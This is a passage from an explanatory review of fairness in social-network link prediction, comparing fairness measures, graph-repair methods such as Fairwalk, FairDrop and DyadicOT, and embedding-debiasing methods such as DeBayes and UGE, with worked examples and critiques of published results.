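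Both procedures need the exact distance between every pair of people. Computing these distances took less than two seconds on graphs of up to about 3,300 nodes, but the computation grows with the square of the number of people. Marey and colleagues suggest that approximate distances could help with large graphs.

### Equal accuracy

A predictor can also be less accurate for some groups' links than for others'. Li and colleagues measure this with signed versions of the two-way gaps, subtracting the same-group rate from the cross-group rate. A negative value means the predictor favours same-group pairs, whereas the absolute gaps don't show which pairs are favoured. The researchers tested six predictors on three graphs with gender as the attribute, and found lower accuracy for cross-gender links in every case.

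A predictor that finds the same share of true links in every group pair, say 80%, can still make many more false suggestions for one pair. AUC and Hits@50 also take non-links into account, and they can be compared across kinds of link, as Luo and colleagues did with Hits@50 for communities. Equal accuracy still does not guarantee equal exposure. The perfect predictor has an AUC of 1 for every group pair, but 53% of the links it predicts are A–A.

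### Which disparity each measure detects

The table includes representation bias for comparison, although it concerns embeddings rather than links. Buyl and De Bie note that a predictor can be unfair even if its embeddings contain no trace of the attribute, because it may combine them with other information.

| Measure | Disparity it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, two-way | Different average scores for same-group and cross-group pairs | Differences between A–A and B–B pairs; order in the list |
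| Demographic parity gap, all group pairs | Different average scores for any two group pairs | Order in the list; whether the difference reflects real links |
| Equal opportunity gap | Lower scores for one kind of true link (only between same-group and cross-group links in the two-way version) | False suggestions; ties that people never had the chance to form |
| Acceptance-rate parity | Some kinds of pair reach the top of the list more often than others, relative to the number possible | Order within the top of the list |
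| Separate accuracy for each kind of link | Links of one kind are harder to find | Unequal shares of the list |
| NDKL and AWRF | A mix of group pairs that departs from the target, especially near the top | Unfairness in the target itself; differences between individual users' lists |
| k-hop fairness gap | Groups with unequal predicted access to a group at a given distance | Order in the list; whether the gap comes from the predictor or the graph |
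| Representation bias | Embeddings that reveal the attribute | Unequal treatment in the predicted links |

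## Does changing the graph before training help?

Changing the graph before training can make predicted links depend less on gender or region, but it usually lowers accuracy, and a more balanced graph doesn't always lead to more balanced suggestions. The changes affect only the copy of the graph that the predictor learns from, so users' actual connections stay the same. Some methods remove, add or reweight links, while others change how random walkers move along them.

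All of these methods require every user's group as input, so a platform would have to collect or infer the attribute for users who have not disclosed it.

### Fairwalk: pick the group first

In the simplest version of node2vec's random walks, every neighbour is equally likely to be next. Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, replaced that single choice with two:

1. Among the groups that have at least one member in the current person's neighbourhood, pick one at random, with equal chances.
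2. Pick a random neighbour from that group.

Suppose the current person has eight male and two female neighbours. An ordinary walker steps to a woman 20% of the time, while Fairwalk raises this to 50%. Each woman's chance of being chosen next rises from 10% to 25%, and each man's falls from 10% to 6.25%. If all ten neighbours are men, there is only one group to pick, so Fairwalk changes nothing.

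In the 100-person example, about one in eight members of A would have no friend in B if links formed independently at the stated rates. Fairwalk would not change a walker's chances of stepping from those people to any particular friend. The gap between the two groups' chances of stepping to a member of A would still shrink from 14 percentage points to about 2. Group B's share of all visits would rise from about 30% to almost half, which would give the training process more information about B's members.

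Rahman and colleagues tested the method on Instagram users who followed each other, 82,607 in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London. They inferred gender and race (African, Asian or Caucasian) from profile pictures with Face++, a face-analysis service. They kept only users for whom its best guess scored clearly higher than the next, but some labels are probably still wrong.

The Fairwalk paper first compared acceptance rates, the share of possible pairs of each kind that the system recommended. Fairwalk cut the variance of these rates by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 61% for race in London. For gender in London, the paper's text gives a 91% cut, but the variances in its table imply about 82%.

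The effect on individual users' suggestions was smaller. In Los Angeles, women made up an average of 60.3% of a user's suggestions with node2vec and 56.8% with Fairwalk. In London, their share fell from 61.2% to 59.5%, close to their share of users' existing friends (59.7%). Fairwalk therefore did little more in London than remove node2vec's slight amplification of women's share.

Giving every group an equal chance can also be an odd target when the groups differ greatly in size. Only 5.9% of the Los Angeles users had the label Asian. If someone had one Asian friend and 19 friends from the other two groups, the Asian friend would receive a third of the walker's steps from that person. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Fairwalk could use other targets, such as the groups' real proportions.

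### CrossWalk: head for the boundary

Fairwalk has no effect on people whose friends are all in one group, so it does little for someone deep inside a segregated cluster. Khajehnejad and colleagues designed CrossWalk to steer random walks from inside these clusters towards the edge of the group.

CrossWalk first sends ordinary walkers out from each person u and records m(u), the share of the people they visit who belong to other groups. A high value means that u is close to a group boundary. If all links start with equal weight, the chance of stepping from person v to neighbour u is then:

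- **Same group:** (1 − α) × m(u)^p / (sum of m^p over v's same-group neighbours)
- **Another group:** (α / number of other groups among v's neighbours) × m(u)^p / (sum of m^p over v's neighbours in u's group)

The setting α is the chance that the walker leaves v's group when v has neighbours both inside and outside it. A higher p makes the walker favour moves towards group boundaries more strongly. If all of v's neighbours are in v's own group, the chances of moving to each of them are scaled up to total 100%.

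If a man has ten male friends, one with m = 0.4 and nine with m = 0.1, setting p = 2 gives the first a weight of 0.16 and the others 0.01 each. The walker then moves to the friend near the boundary 64% of the time, compared with 10% in an ordinary walk or in Fairwalk.

Khajehnejad and colleagues tested link prediction on a Facebook graph of Rice University students and a Twitter graph of 3,560 users. They grouped the students by age (344 were 20, and 97 were 18 or 19) and the Twitter users by political leaning. On both graphs, CrossWalk reduced the variance in accuracy between kinds of link more than Fairwalk did, with a slight loss of overall accuracy. In a separate test of how evenly information spreads from a chosen set of users, Fairwalk increased the disparity on Twitter.

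These results don't show how well CrossWalk works for gender or geography. Its low AUC in Marey and colleagues' gender test, described earlier, suggests that tuning CrossWalk to mix the groups thoroughly can also destroy most of the information about who knows whom.

### FairDrop: remove more same-group links

FairDrop, by Spinelli and colleagues, randomly removes links before each round of training. It keeps each cross-group link with probability ½ + δ and each same-group link with probability ½ − δ. At δ = 0, it treats all links alike. At δ = ½, it removes every same-group link and keeps every cross-group one. For values in between, the predictor trains on a different random version of the graph each round, so no link disappears permanently.

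Spinelli and colleagues used δ = 0.25 in their main tests, which keeps 75% of cross-group links and 25% of same-group ones. In the 100-person example, about 90 of the 120 cross-group links and 54 of the 216 same-group links would remain. Assortativity would fall from 0.14 to −0.33, changing the graph from mildly homophilous to strongly heterophilous. A δ of about 0.08 would bring it to zero. A single δ is therefore unlikely to suit both gender, for which assortativity is often low, and country, for which it is very high.

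FairDrop had only a small effect on a standard graph neural network. On three citation graphs, with a paper's topic as the sensitive attribute, the two-way demographic parity gap started between 43 and 54 percentage points and fell by less than 2. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the gap fell by as much as 6 points but rose slightly on one graph.

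Node embeddings changed more. Spinelli and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict continent from embeddings of a co-authorship graph and gender from those of a Facebook graph. The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups, so random guessing scores 20% for the five continents and 50% for the two genders.

| Attribute and classifier | Attribute recovered: Fairwalk | Attribute recovered: FairDrop | Links predicted: Fairwalk | Links predicted: FairDrop |
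|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, logistic regression | 53.5% | 31.6% | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Continent, neural network | 74.2% | 34.4% | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| Continent, random forest | 20.8% | 20.0% | 90.9% | 87.2% |
| Gender, logistic regression | 53.1% | 51.3% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Gender, neural network | 58.9% | 49.9% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Gender, random forest | 53.5% | 50.0% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

FairDrop hid continent much better than Fairwalk but predicted links about 4 to 5 points less accurately. The random forest could barely predict continent from Fairwalk's embeddings, but the neural network predicted it correctly 74% of the time. There was little information about gender to hide. The comparison has no results for uncorrected node2vec, so it doesn't show how much information either method removed.

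*Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023) presents a follow-up method that learns which links to drop. It starts with a trained graph neural network and adds a small second network that selects which links to keep, based on the embeddings at each link's two ends. The two networks then train together to predict links accurately while reducing the covariance between a pair's score and whether the pair is in the same group. The paper reports better accuracy and fairness on five graphs, including the two in the table.

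### FairAdj: learn new weights for the links

FairAdj, from the 2021 paper *On Dyadic Fairness*, gives links new weights instead of dropping them at random. According to Spinelli and colleagues, it combines two optimisations, one that trains a graph neural network to predict links and another that adjusts the table of links to make the predictions fairer.

A simple bound shows why this can work when a predictor scores pairs by dot product. Let a and b be the average embeddings of groups A and B, and suppose that no embedding is longer than Q. Then

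|average same-group score − average cross-group score| ≤ Q × ‖a − b‖

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two averages. To see why, ignore the small effect of pairing people with themselves. The average score is a·a for A–A pairs, b·b for B–B pairs and a·b for A–B pairs. If a fraction f of same-group pairs are A–A, the difference is (fa − (1 − f)b)·(a − b). The first factor can't be longer than Q, which gives the bound. For example, if the averages are 0.2 apart and Q is 1.5, the gap is at most 0.3.

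In a graph neural network, giving cross-group links more weight makes the two groups' neighbourhoods more alike, which brings a and b closer together. But the bound applies only to average dot products. Once the scores are converted to probabilities, the average probabilities can differ even if a and b are equal.

FairAdj reduces the two-way gap more than FairDrop does, but it also lowers AUC more. On the seven-topic citation graph, it produced the 21-point reduction described earlier, while AUC fell from 88.0% to 79.0%. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (Liu, Chen and Imani, 2024) also tested it on a co-authorship graph with continent as the attribute. The gap was 3.6 points, compared with 7.4 for an uncorrected graph neural network, and AUC was 84.5% instead of 90.8%. With gender as the attribute on Google+, a former social network, the gap was 3.8 points instead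 of 6.4, and AUC was only 1.5 points lower.

### Optimal transport: make the groups' links look alike

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. FairEdge, a 2021 method by Laclau and colleagues, uses it to make different groups' patterns of links match. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport*, point out that FairEdge ignores people's other features, which can also carry information about the sensitive attribute. Their own method, DyadicOT, repairs both. For two groups, it works as follows:

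1. Describe each person by a list that contains their features and their row in the table of links.
2. For every member of A and every member of B, calculate a cost: η × (squared distance between their features) + (1 − η) × (squared distance between their rows).
3. Find the cheapest overall matching between the groups. If the groups differ in size, one person can have partial matches with several others.
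4. Move the matched people's lists to a point between them.

Suppose a member of A has the row (1, 1, 1, 0) and their match in B has (1, 0, 0, 1). The repair replaces both rows with their average, (1, ½, ½, ½), so the repaired graph contains fractional links.

Yang and colleagues show that if the two groups' embeddings have identical distributions, no classifier can tell same-group pairs from cross-group pairs better than chance. Matching only the averages would give a weaker guarantee. But the guarantee requires a perfect repair, and the practical algorithm uses a different distance measure from the one in the theorem. The guarantee also assumes that people with identical features and links get identical embeddings, which random-walk methods don't ensure.

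The results on the seven-topic citation graph show both the benefit and the drawback. The rate ratio in the table is the predicted link rate for cross-group pairs divided by the rate for same-group pairs, so 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Method | Assortativity of training graph | Rate ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.77 | 0.27 | 82.9% |
| FairEdge | 0.67 | 0.39 | 66.3% |
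| FairDrop | −0.09 | 0.66 | 53.3% |
| DyadicOT | 0.40 | 0.84 | 61.4% |

DyadicOT came closest to parity, but its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Yang and colleagues call this decrease tolerable. That is hard to accept if half of the test pairs were links, because random guessing would then be 50% accurate.

FairDrop's 53.3% is also far below the 75% to 78% that Spinelli and colleagues got when they used it with node2vec on a version of the same graph. They generated a new altered copy of the graph for every batch of walks, whereas Yang and colleagues describe FairDrop as producing one fairer copy. If Yang and colleagues trained on only one copy, most same-group links would have been missing throughout training. This probably explains much of the difference.

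### FairLP, FairEGM and FairLink

FairLP both adds and removes links. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for cross-gender links partly to their scarcity in the training graph, so the method balances the density of same-group and cross-group links while trying to preserve the graph's other characteristics. In the 100-person example, adding 43 cross-group links and removing 43 same-group ones would equalise the two densities without changing the total number of links. The choice of links matters because adding friendships between people with nothing in common would train the predictor on false patterns. Li and colleagues report a better balance between fairness and accuracy than three earlier methods, and any link predictor can use the modified graph.

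Current, He and colleagues (2022), in *FairEGM*, imitate changes to the graph inside a graph neural network. They offer three versions:

- The first acts as if each person had an artificial partner node whose features offset the bias in that person's embedding. In practice, this means learning a list of numbers to add to each person's combined features.
- The second acts as if everyone had links to a small shared set of artificial nodes.
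- The third learns new weights for existing links.

One part of the network is trained only for accuracy, and the added numbers or weights are trained only for fairness. Fairness here means that each person's predicted links have the same mix of groups as the population.

Current and colleagues tested this on a Facebook graph of 786 people, with gender as the attribute. For each user, they took the 40 people with the highest scores and used KL-divergence to measure how far the group's gender mix departed from the population's. The average divergence was 0.023 for the uncorrected network and 0.008 for the partner-node version, while AUC stayed at 0.79. Learning link weights reduced the divergence only to 0.017. Fairwalk (0.023) and FairAdj (0.033) did not improve on the uncorrected network.

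Forty people chosen at random, however, would score about 0.0125 on average because of chance variation in the gender mix. The uncorrected lists were therefore not far from random, and the corrected ones were more balanced than random lists. The experiment shows that the method can meet its target without sacrificing much when there is little to correct, but it is weaker evidence about highly segregated graphs.

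FairLink, the method of Liu and colleagues, builds a new training graph instead of editing the old one:

1. Start with an artificial graph of the same size as the real one, with random links.
2. Train a predictor, and at each stage calculate its gradient on both graphs. The gradient is the list of adjustments to the predictor's weights that would reduce its errors.
3. Change the artificial graph to minimise (distance between the two gradients) + α × (two-way demographic parity gap) + β × (size of the predictor's weights).
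4. Use the finished graph to train any predictor, with no further fairness correction.

If the gradients are similar throughout training, a predictor trained on the artificial graph should end up with weights similar to those of one trained on the real graph. An exact match would give no reason to expect fairer weights, so α controls the compromise between matching the gradients and improving fairness. The table compares FairLink with an uncorrected graph neural network.

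| Graph and attribute | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, FairLink | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, FairLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship, continent | 7.4 points | 1.3 points | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| Google+, gender | 6.4 points | 1.4 points | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Facebook, gender | 2.0 points | 0.8 points | 94.7% | 93.7% |

These are large relative reductions for a small loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that training other kinds of graph neural network on the artificial graph usually reduced the gap. But FairLink minimises only the two-way gap, so it could still leave A–A pairs with much higher scores than B–B pairs.

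### Does a less homophilous graph give fairer predictions?

Yang and colleagues' results show that lower assortativity doesn't reliably mean fairer predictions. FairDrop brought assortativity closer to zero than DyadicOT did, but its predictions were further from parity. On a second citation graph, DyadicOT lowered assortativity only from 0.67 to 0.57, yet the rate ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.65.

The 100-person example shows two reasons for this. The table gives the average number of common neighbours for each group pair in one version of the graph after FairDrop removed links.

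| δ | Assortativity | A–A | A–B | B–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links removed | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

At δ = 0.08, homophily is gone, but A–A pairs still have twice as many common neighbours as B–B pairs. This is because members of A still have more links, which lowering homophily doesn't correct.

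At δ = 0.5, the method removes every same-group link and leaves only cross-group ones, so two people can have a common friend only if they are in the same group. A predictor that counts common neighbours would then give every cross-group pair a score of zero and suggest only same-group links, the opposite of what the method is for. The effect on graph neural networks would probably be weaker, because they also use direct links and personal features.

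A person's features can also preserve group differences after the links have changed. Spinelli and colleagues acknowledge that FairDrop doesn't address this, and suggest combining it with other methods. For example, one could also try to remove the attribute from the embeddings, as DeBayes does.

### Do these methods throw away useful information?

Same-group links are still real links, so hiding them from a predictor can make it worse at finding others. Fairwalk's precision and recall were always lower than node2vec's. Rahman and colleagues say this is to be expected because the links they held out for testing came from the same biased network. A predictor that departs from the network's existing pattern will score worse even if people would welcome its suggestions.

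This is a fair point about the test, but it doesn't show that the suggestions were good. Random suggestions would also depart from the existing pattern and have low precision. To tell useful new suggestions from poor ones, a platform would need to show them to people and see which they accept.

The drop in performance also seems to depend on how strongly the attribute shapes the graph. FairLink lost 1 point of AUC or less for gender and 2 points for continent, while DyadicOT lost more than 20 points of accuracy for topic on highly homophilous citation graphs. The methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it makes sense that removing gender's influence would hurt predictions little if gender explains few of the links.

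Removing links can even improve predictions. On the seven-topic graph, FairDrop raised a standard network's AUC from 88.0% to 90.1%, but dropping links without regard to group raised it by the same amount. The improvement therefore came from the dropout, not from FairDrop's preference for keeping cross-group links. Random dropout is a common way to stop a neural network from memorising its training data.

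### Can they handle large graphs?

Fairwalk and FairDrop need only a list of existing links and each person's group, so their memory use grows roughly with the number of links. Spinelli and colleagues report that training a graph neural network on the seven-topic graph took 2 seconds with FairDrop, compared with 16 to 41 seconds with FairAdj. On the co-authorship graph, node2vec with FairDrop took 50 seconds, while Fairwalk took about 280.

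Methods that work with the full table of links need much more memory. The Los Angeles Instagram graph has 482,305 links, but a table of its 82,607 users has 6.8 billion entries, which would take about 27 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ten times as many users would need 100 times as much memory. Optimal-transport repair is especially demanding because it replaces many of the table's zeros with fractions, so a program can no longer save space by storing only the links. It also needs a transport cost for every pair of people in different groups.

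Liu and colleagues use a small neural network to generate FairLink's links from the artificial people's features, which takes less computation than learning each link separately. They also argue that a platform could create the corrected graph once and reuse it for many predictors. But the largest graph they tested had fewer than 20,000 nodes, and they leave creating a smaller corrected graph to future work.

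## Can the attribute be removed from node embeddings?

Several methods make gender or region much harder to predict from node embeddings. But when the attribute strongly affects which nodes are linked, these methods usually either leave some information about it in the embeddings or make link prediction much less accurate. Removing the attribute also doesn't guarantee that a predictor will treat the groups' links equally.

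These methods change how a model learns its embeddings, instead of changing the graph first. They still need to know people's groups during training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two neural networks. The first builds the embeddings used to predict links. The second, called the discriminator, learns to predict each person's attribute from their embedding. Training penalises the first network whenever the discriminator succeeds.

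In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) considered what users would expect from a button that told a system to ignore their gender when recommending movies. They interpreted this expectation as a requirement that the recommendations be statistically independent of gender. Enforcing this separately for millions of possible recommendations would be impractical, so they required the user's embedding to be independent of gender. Any score that depends on the user only through the embedding is then independent of gender too.

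For one attribute, the first network minimises

link prediction error + λ × log D

where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the person's true attribute. If changing the embedding lowers D from 0.9 to 0.5, log D falls from −0.11 to −0.69. The setting λ controls how much link accuracy the network will give up for such a change. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the new embeddings.

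In theory, a powerful enough pair of networks removes all information about the attribute as λ grows without limit. Giving everyone the same embedding would also remove it, but would be useless for predicting links.

Bose and Hamilton also wanted to let users choose which attributes to hide. They trained a separate filter for each attribute and averaged the outputs of the filters a user selected. During training, they switched filters on and off at random so that the model would learn to handle many combinations of attributes.

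The method was tested on MovieLens, a set of movie ratings, by training a new classifier on the finished embeddings. The classifier's AUC for gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511, almost the same as guessing. Its predictions of age and occupation became slightly worse than always guessing the most common value. The typical error in predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars.

The method did less well on Freebase, a database of facts, where the "sensitive" attributes were types of entity. The AUC for predicting these attributes fell only from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. An entity's type largely determines which facts can be true of it, so hiding the type removes much of the information needed to predict those facts. Region may pose a similar problem in friendship graphs because it explains many of the links.

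None of these datasets contains friendships. MovieLens links people to movies, and a third dataset links Reddit users to the communities where they comment. In a friendship graph, by contrast, both ends of a link are people with a sensitive attribute.

### FLIP: hide whether a pair shares a group

In *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020) designed FLIP, an adversarial method for predicting links between people. They argue that hiding each person's gender may not be enough, because a predictor could still favour same-gender links in a homophilous network. FLIP's discriminator therefore receives two people's embeddings and predicts whether they share a gender.

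FLIP learns its embeddings from random walks, as DeepWalk does, and passes each pair of embeddings to a small network that predicts links. The embeddings minimise

(1 − α) × random-walk error − α × discriminator error + β × link prediction error

The minus sign rewards embeddings that make the discriminator wrong. Masrour and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.2.

Fairness was measured by modularity, S − E, the numerator of the assortativity formula. The table shows how far the gender modularity of each method's predicted network fell below that of the real network. A negative figure means the predictions increased segregation.

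| Network | DeepWalk: AUC | DeepWalk: reduction | FLIP: AUC | FLIP: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch school (26 students) | 0.529 | −5% | 0.658 | 36% |
| Facebook (1,034 people) | 0.951 | 9% | 0.860 | 35% |
| Google+ (4,938 people) | 0.771 | 17% | 0.858 | 21% |

FLIP reduced modularity more than DeepWalk on all three networks, but the change on Facebook was small in absolute terms. Same-gender pairs there had a 5.3% chance of a link, compared with 4.7% for cross-gender pairs. With equal numbers of women and men, FLIP's 35% reduction in modularity would lower the same-gender share of links only from 53% to 52%. FLIP also lost 9 points of AUC. Reversing 3% of DeepWalk's predictions afterwards did better on both measures, reducing modularity by 50% with an AUC of 0.901.

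FLIP's higher AUC on the other two networks probably comes from its link-prediction network, since DeepWalk's embeddings were used only in a logistic regression. Masrour and colleagues don't report results for FLIP without the discriminator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. They also measured only the predicted links, so it is unclear how much gender information remained in the embeddings.

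### DeBayes: put the group pattern somewhere else

DeBayes, by Buyl and De Bie, stores the group pattern in a separate part of the model so that the embeddings need not encode it, then discards that part before predicting links. This avoids training two networks against each other.

The method builds on conditional network embedding (CNE), which combines two sources of information about each pair. One is a prior, the chance of a link before the model considers the embeddings. The other is the distance between the two embeddings, which training makes short for linked people and longer for unlinked ones. Bayes' rule combines them:

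odds of a link = prior odds × (how common this distance is among linked pairs / how common it is among unlinked pairs)

If the prior already explains a link, training has less reason to put the two people close together. DeBayes uses this in three steps:

1. Build a biased prior. For every person u and every group s, the prior chances of a link between u and the members of s must add up to the number of neighbours that u really has in s.
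2. Train the embeddings with this prior. They mainly capture patterns that the prior doesn't explain.
3. Predict links with the same embeddings but an oblivious prior, which ignores groups. For every person u, the prior chances of a link with everyone else must add up to u's total number of neighbours.

Of the many priors that satisfy these constraints, DeBayes uses the one with maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond them. The table gives the priors for the 100-person example if everyone has the average number of links to each group. The last column uses a simpler prior that keeps only the graph's overall link rate.

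| Group pair | Biased prior (training) | Oblivious prior (degrees) | Oblivious prior (overall rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 10% | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| A–B | 5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| B–B | 5% | 3.6% | 6.8% |

Suppose an A–A pair and an A–B pair have the same distance between their embeddings, and this distance is twice as common among linked pairs as among unlinked ones. With the biased prior, the A–A pair has an 18.2% chance of a link and the A–B pair has a 9.5% chance. With the overall link rate as the prior, both have a 12.7% chance.

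The middle column shows a weakness of the standard method. Members of A have more links, so a prior that preserves everyone's degree still favours A–A pairs. The method reduces the two-way demographic parity gap from 3.5 points to 1.7, but increases the largest gap between group pairs from 5 points to 5.8. Buyl and De Bie acknowledge that degrees can depend on the attribute and suggest the overall-rate prior for such cases.

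### What DeBayes removed

Buyl and De Bie tested the method on two datasets. One was a co-authorship graph from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, with 3,980 authors and 6,965 links. They chose authors from eight machine learning and data mining venues, left out Africa and Antarctica, and used each author's listed affiliation to assign one of the five remaining continents. The other was a smaller version of MovieLens with 100,000 ratings, where the attributes were gender, seven age brackets and 21 occupations.

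Each experiment was run ten times, with about 20% of the links hidden each time. Representation bias was measured by training two classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine set up to draw curved boundaries between groups.

On MovieLens, neither a logistic regression nor a support vector machine could predict gender, age or occupation from DeBayes's embeddings much better than chance, and link prediction lost little accuracy. On DBLP, the logistic regression became worse at predicting continent, but the support vector machine could still predict it well.

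Small clusters of co-authors may explain the difference. The biased prior encodes how many co-authors each person has on each continent, but not who they are. People who write papers together therefore still end up close together in the embedding, and most of them probably work on the same continent. A classifier with curved boundaries can learn each cluster's continent even if clusters from different continents are intermixed.

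Bose and Hamilton's adversarial method kept the support vector machine from predicting continent, but it greatly reduced AUC. Fairwalk made gender slightly easier to predict on MovieLens and had no significant effect on DBLP, where many authors have co-authors from only one continent.

DeBayes also reduced the disparities in predicted links. On DBLP, ordinary CNE already had the smallest demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps of the existing methods, and the biased prior reduced them further. On MovieLens, however, both DeBayes and the adversarial method left larger gender disparities in the predicted links than a random predictor had, even though gender was no longer recoverable from their embeddings. These disparities were small even before correction. DeBayes's oblivious prior may explain some of its remaining disparity, because it preserves any difference in how many movies women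 and men rated.

### Reweighting links and choosing biased contrasts

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) left DeBayes out of their tests in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations*, partly because they found that its embeddings were hardly more useful than random ones on large graphs. Their own method, UGE, works with many kinds of embedding model. It assumes that the observed graph began as an unseen graph that the sensitive attribute had not influenced, and that the attribute then redirected some of the links.

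One version of UGE gives each link a weight in training. If the sensitive attribute is the only one considered, the weight for a group pair is

(share of all possible pairs) / (share of actual links)

In the 100-person example, A–A pairs make up 35.8% of possible pairs and 52.7% of links, so each A–A link is weighted 0.68 and every other link 1.36. The 177 A–A links then count as 120, the 120 A–B links as 163 and the 39 B–B links as 53, which makes the ratio of weighted links to possible pairs the same for all three types of pair.

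A second version adds a penalty when the average score for a combination of attributes differs from the average for all pairs with the same non-sensitive attributes. The combined version uses both corrections. Wang and colleagues tested it on two samples of Pokec users, each covering two regions in a different part of Slovakia. The table shows how often a logistic regression predicted the attribute correctly.

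| Embedding model | Attribute | Uncorrected | Adversarial | UGE, combined | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | Gender | 62.3% | 58.4% | 57.5% | 49.2% |
| Graph attention network | Region | 82.0% | 72.2% | 63.6% | 49.7% |
| node2vec | Gender | 52.4% | 52.4% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| node2vec | Region | 86.9% | 84.2% | 63.5% | 49.9% |

UGE hid region much better than the adversarial method did, and Wang and colleagues report that it usually lost less accuracy in ranking links. But a classifier could still predict region about 14 points better from UGE embeddings than from random ones. The DBLP experiment suggests that a more flexible classifier might do better still.

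*A Debiasing Framework for Graph Neural Networks Using Contrastive Learning* (Bhatt) proposes a related correction. Link predictors usually learn by contrasting real links with random pairs of nodes. In the example, 53% of the real links are A–A but only 36% of random pairs are, so group membership helps the model tell them apart. Bhatt instead draws the random pairs with the same mix of groups as the real links, which makes group membership useless for the task. *Residual2Vec* (Kojaku, 2021) had already used random graphs to debias embeddings.

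To see why this works, let P₀ be the probability of drawing a given random pair. A model trained on such contrasts learns that the probability of a link is proportional to

P₀ × e^(dot product of the two embeddings)

If P₀ already contains the group pattern, the dot product only has to capture what is left. DeBayes uses a similar idea, but with a prior instead of random pairs.

Bhatt reports that the method reduced bias with less loss of accuracy than Fairwalk, CrossWalk and a method that deletes the direction most associated with the attribute. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the claim is weakly supported. Its Facebook graph also had almost no clustering by gender to remove.

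Both corrections use averages for each group pair, which can miss monophily. In the extreme example from earlier, half of each gender prefers female friends and half prefers male friends. Every group pair then has the same link rate, so UGE's weights would all be 1 and Bhatt's random pairs would be no different from ordinary ones. Gender would still be recoverable from friends of friends. DeBayes should handle this case better, because its prior records each person's mix of friends.

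### Penalising unfair links instead

A year after DeBayes, Buyl and De Bie (2021), in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, stopped trying to clean the embeddings and targeted the predicted links. Their method adds a penalty to training:

link prediction error + γ × (KL-divergence from the nearest fair model to the current one)

The nearest fair model is the one that meets the chosen fairness criterion with the smallest divergence. To find it for demographic parity, the method multiplies the odds of every link within a given group pair by the same factor. The crude predictor from the 100-person example scores A–A pairs at 10% and all others at 5%. Multiplying the A–A odds by 0.66 and the other odds by 1.38 brings every score to 6.8%. The divergence summed over all 4,950 pairs is about 21, compared with zero for a model that already met the criterion.

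The table compares CNE plus this penalty (γ = 100) with DeBayes and the adversarial method at its strongest setting. Both gaps measure the largest difference between any two group pairs.

| Graph and method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Representation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political blogs, party** | | | | |
| CNE, uncorrected | 0.962 | 0.077 | 0.226 | 0.979 |
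| DeBayes | 0.937 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.699 |
| Parity penalty | 0.882 | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.765 |
| Opportunity penalty | 0.959 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.971 |
| Adversarial | 0.544 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.595 |
| **Facebook, gender** | | | | |
| CNE, uncorrected | 0.982 | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.601 |
| DeBayes | 0.981 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.592 |
| Parity penalty | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.594 |
| Opportunity penalty | 0.980 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.607 |
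| Adversarial | 0.904 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.586 |

The paper's text says that DeBayes did not improve on CNE's fairness, but its figures show a large improvement for political blogs. DeBayes's demographic parity gap on that graph was almost as small as the parity penalty's, and its AUC was much higher. On the Facebook graph, DeBayes changed almost nothing, so its success at hiding gender in movie ratings did not carry over to this friendship graph, although gender was already hard to recover there.

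The opportunity penalty cut the equal opportunity gap by 81% for political blogs and 93% for gender, with hardly any loss of AUC, but the attribute remained as easy to recover as before. When Buyl and De Bie added the same penalty to a simpler dot-product model on Facebook, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.015 to 0.005, while representation bias rose from 0.630 to 0.769. A model may need to encode the groups to treat their links equally.

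The penalty is slow to compute. Training CNE on the Facebook graph took about 6 minutes without it, 14 with the opportunity version and 34 with the parity version. DeBayes took no longer than CNE. Buyl and De Bie suggest calculating the penalty on a sample of pairs to save time.

### Do attribute-free embeddings guarantee fair links?

Yang and colleagues' result implies that demographic parity holds if the two groups' embeddings have exactly the same distribution and the predictor uses only the embeddings. Wang and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that unbiased embeddings lead to fair predictions.

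Removing the attribute doesn't guarantee equal opportunity, however. Suppose the embeddings record only whether someone plays chess, which is equally common in groups A and B and so doesn't reveal anyone's group. If most A–A friends met at a chess club and most A–B friends met at work, the predictor will find a larger share of the true A–A links than of the true A–B links.

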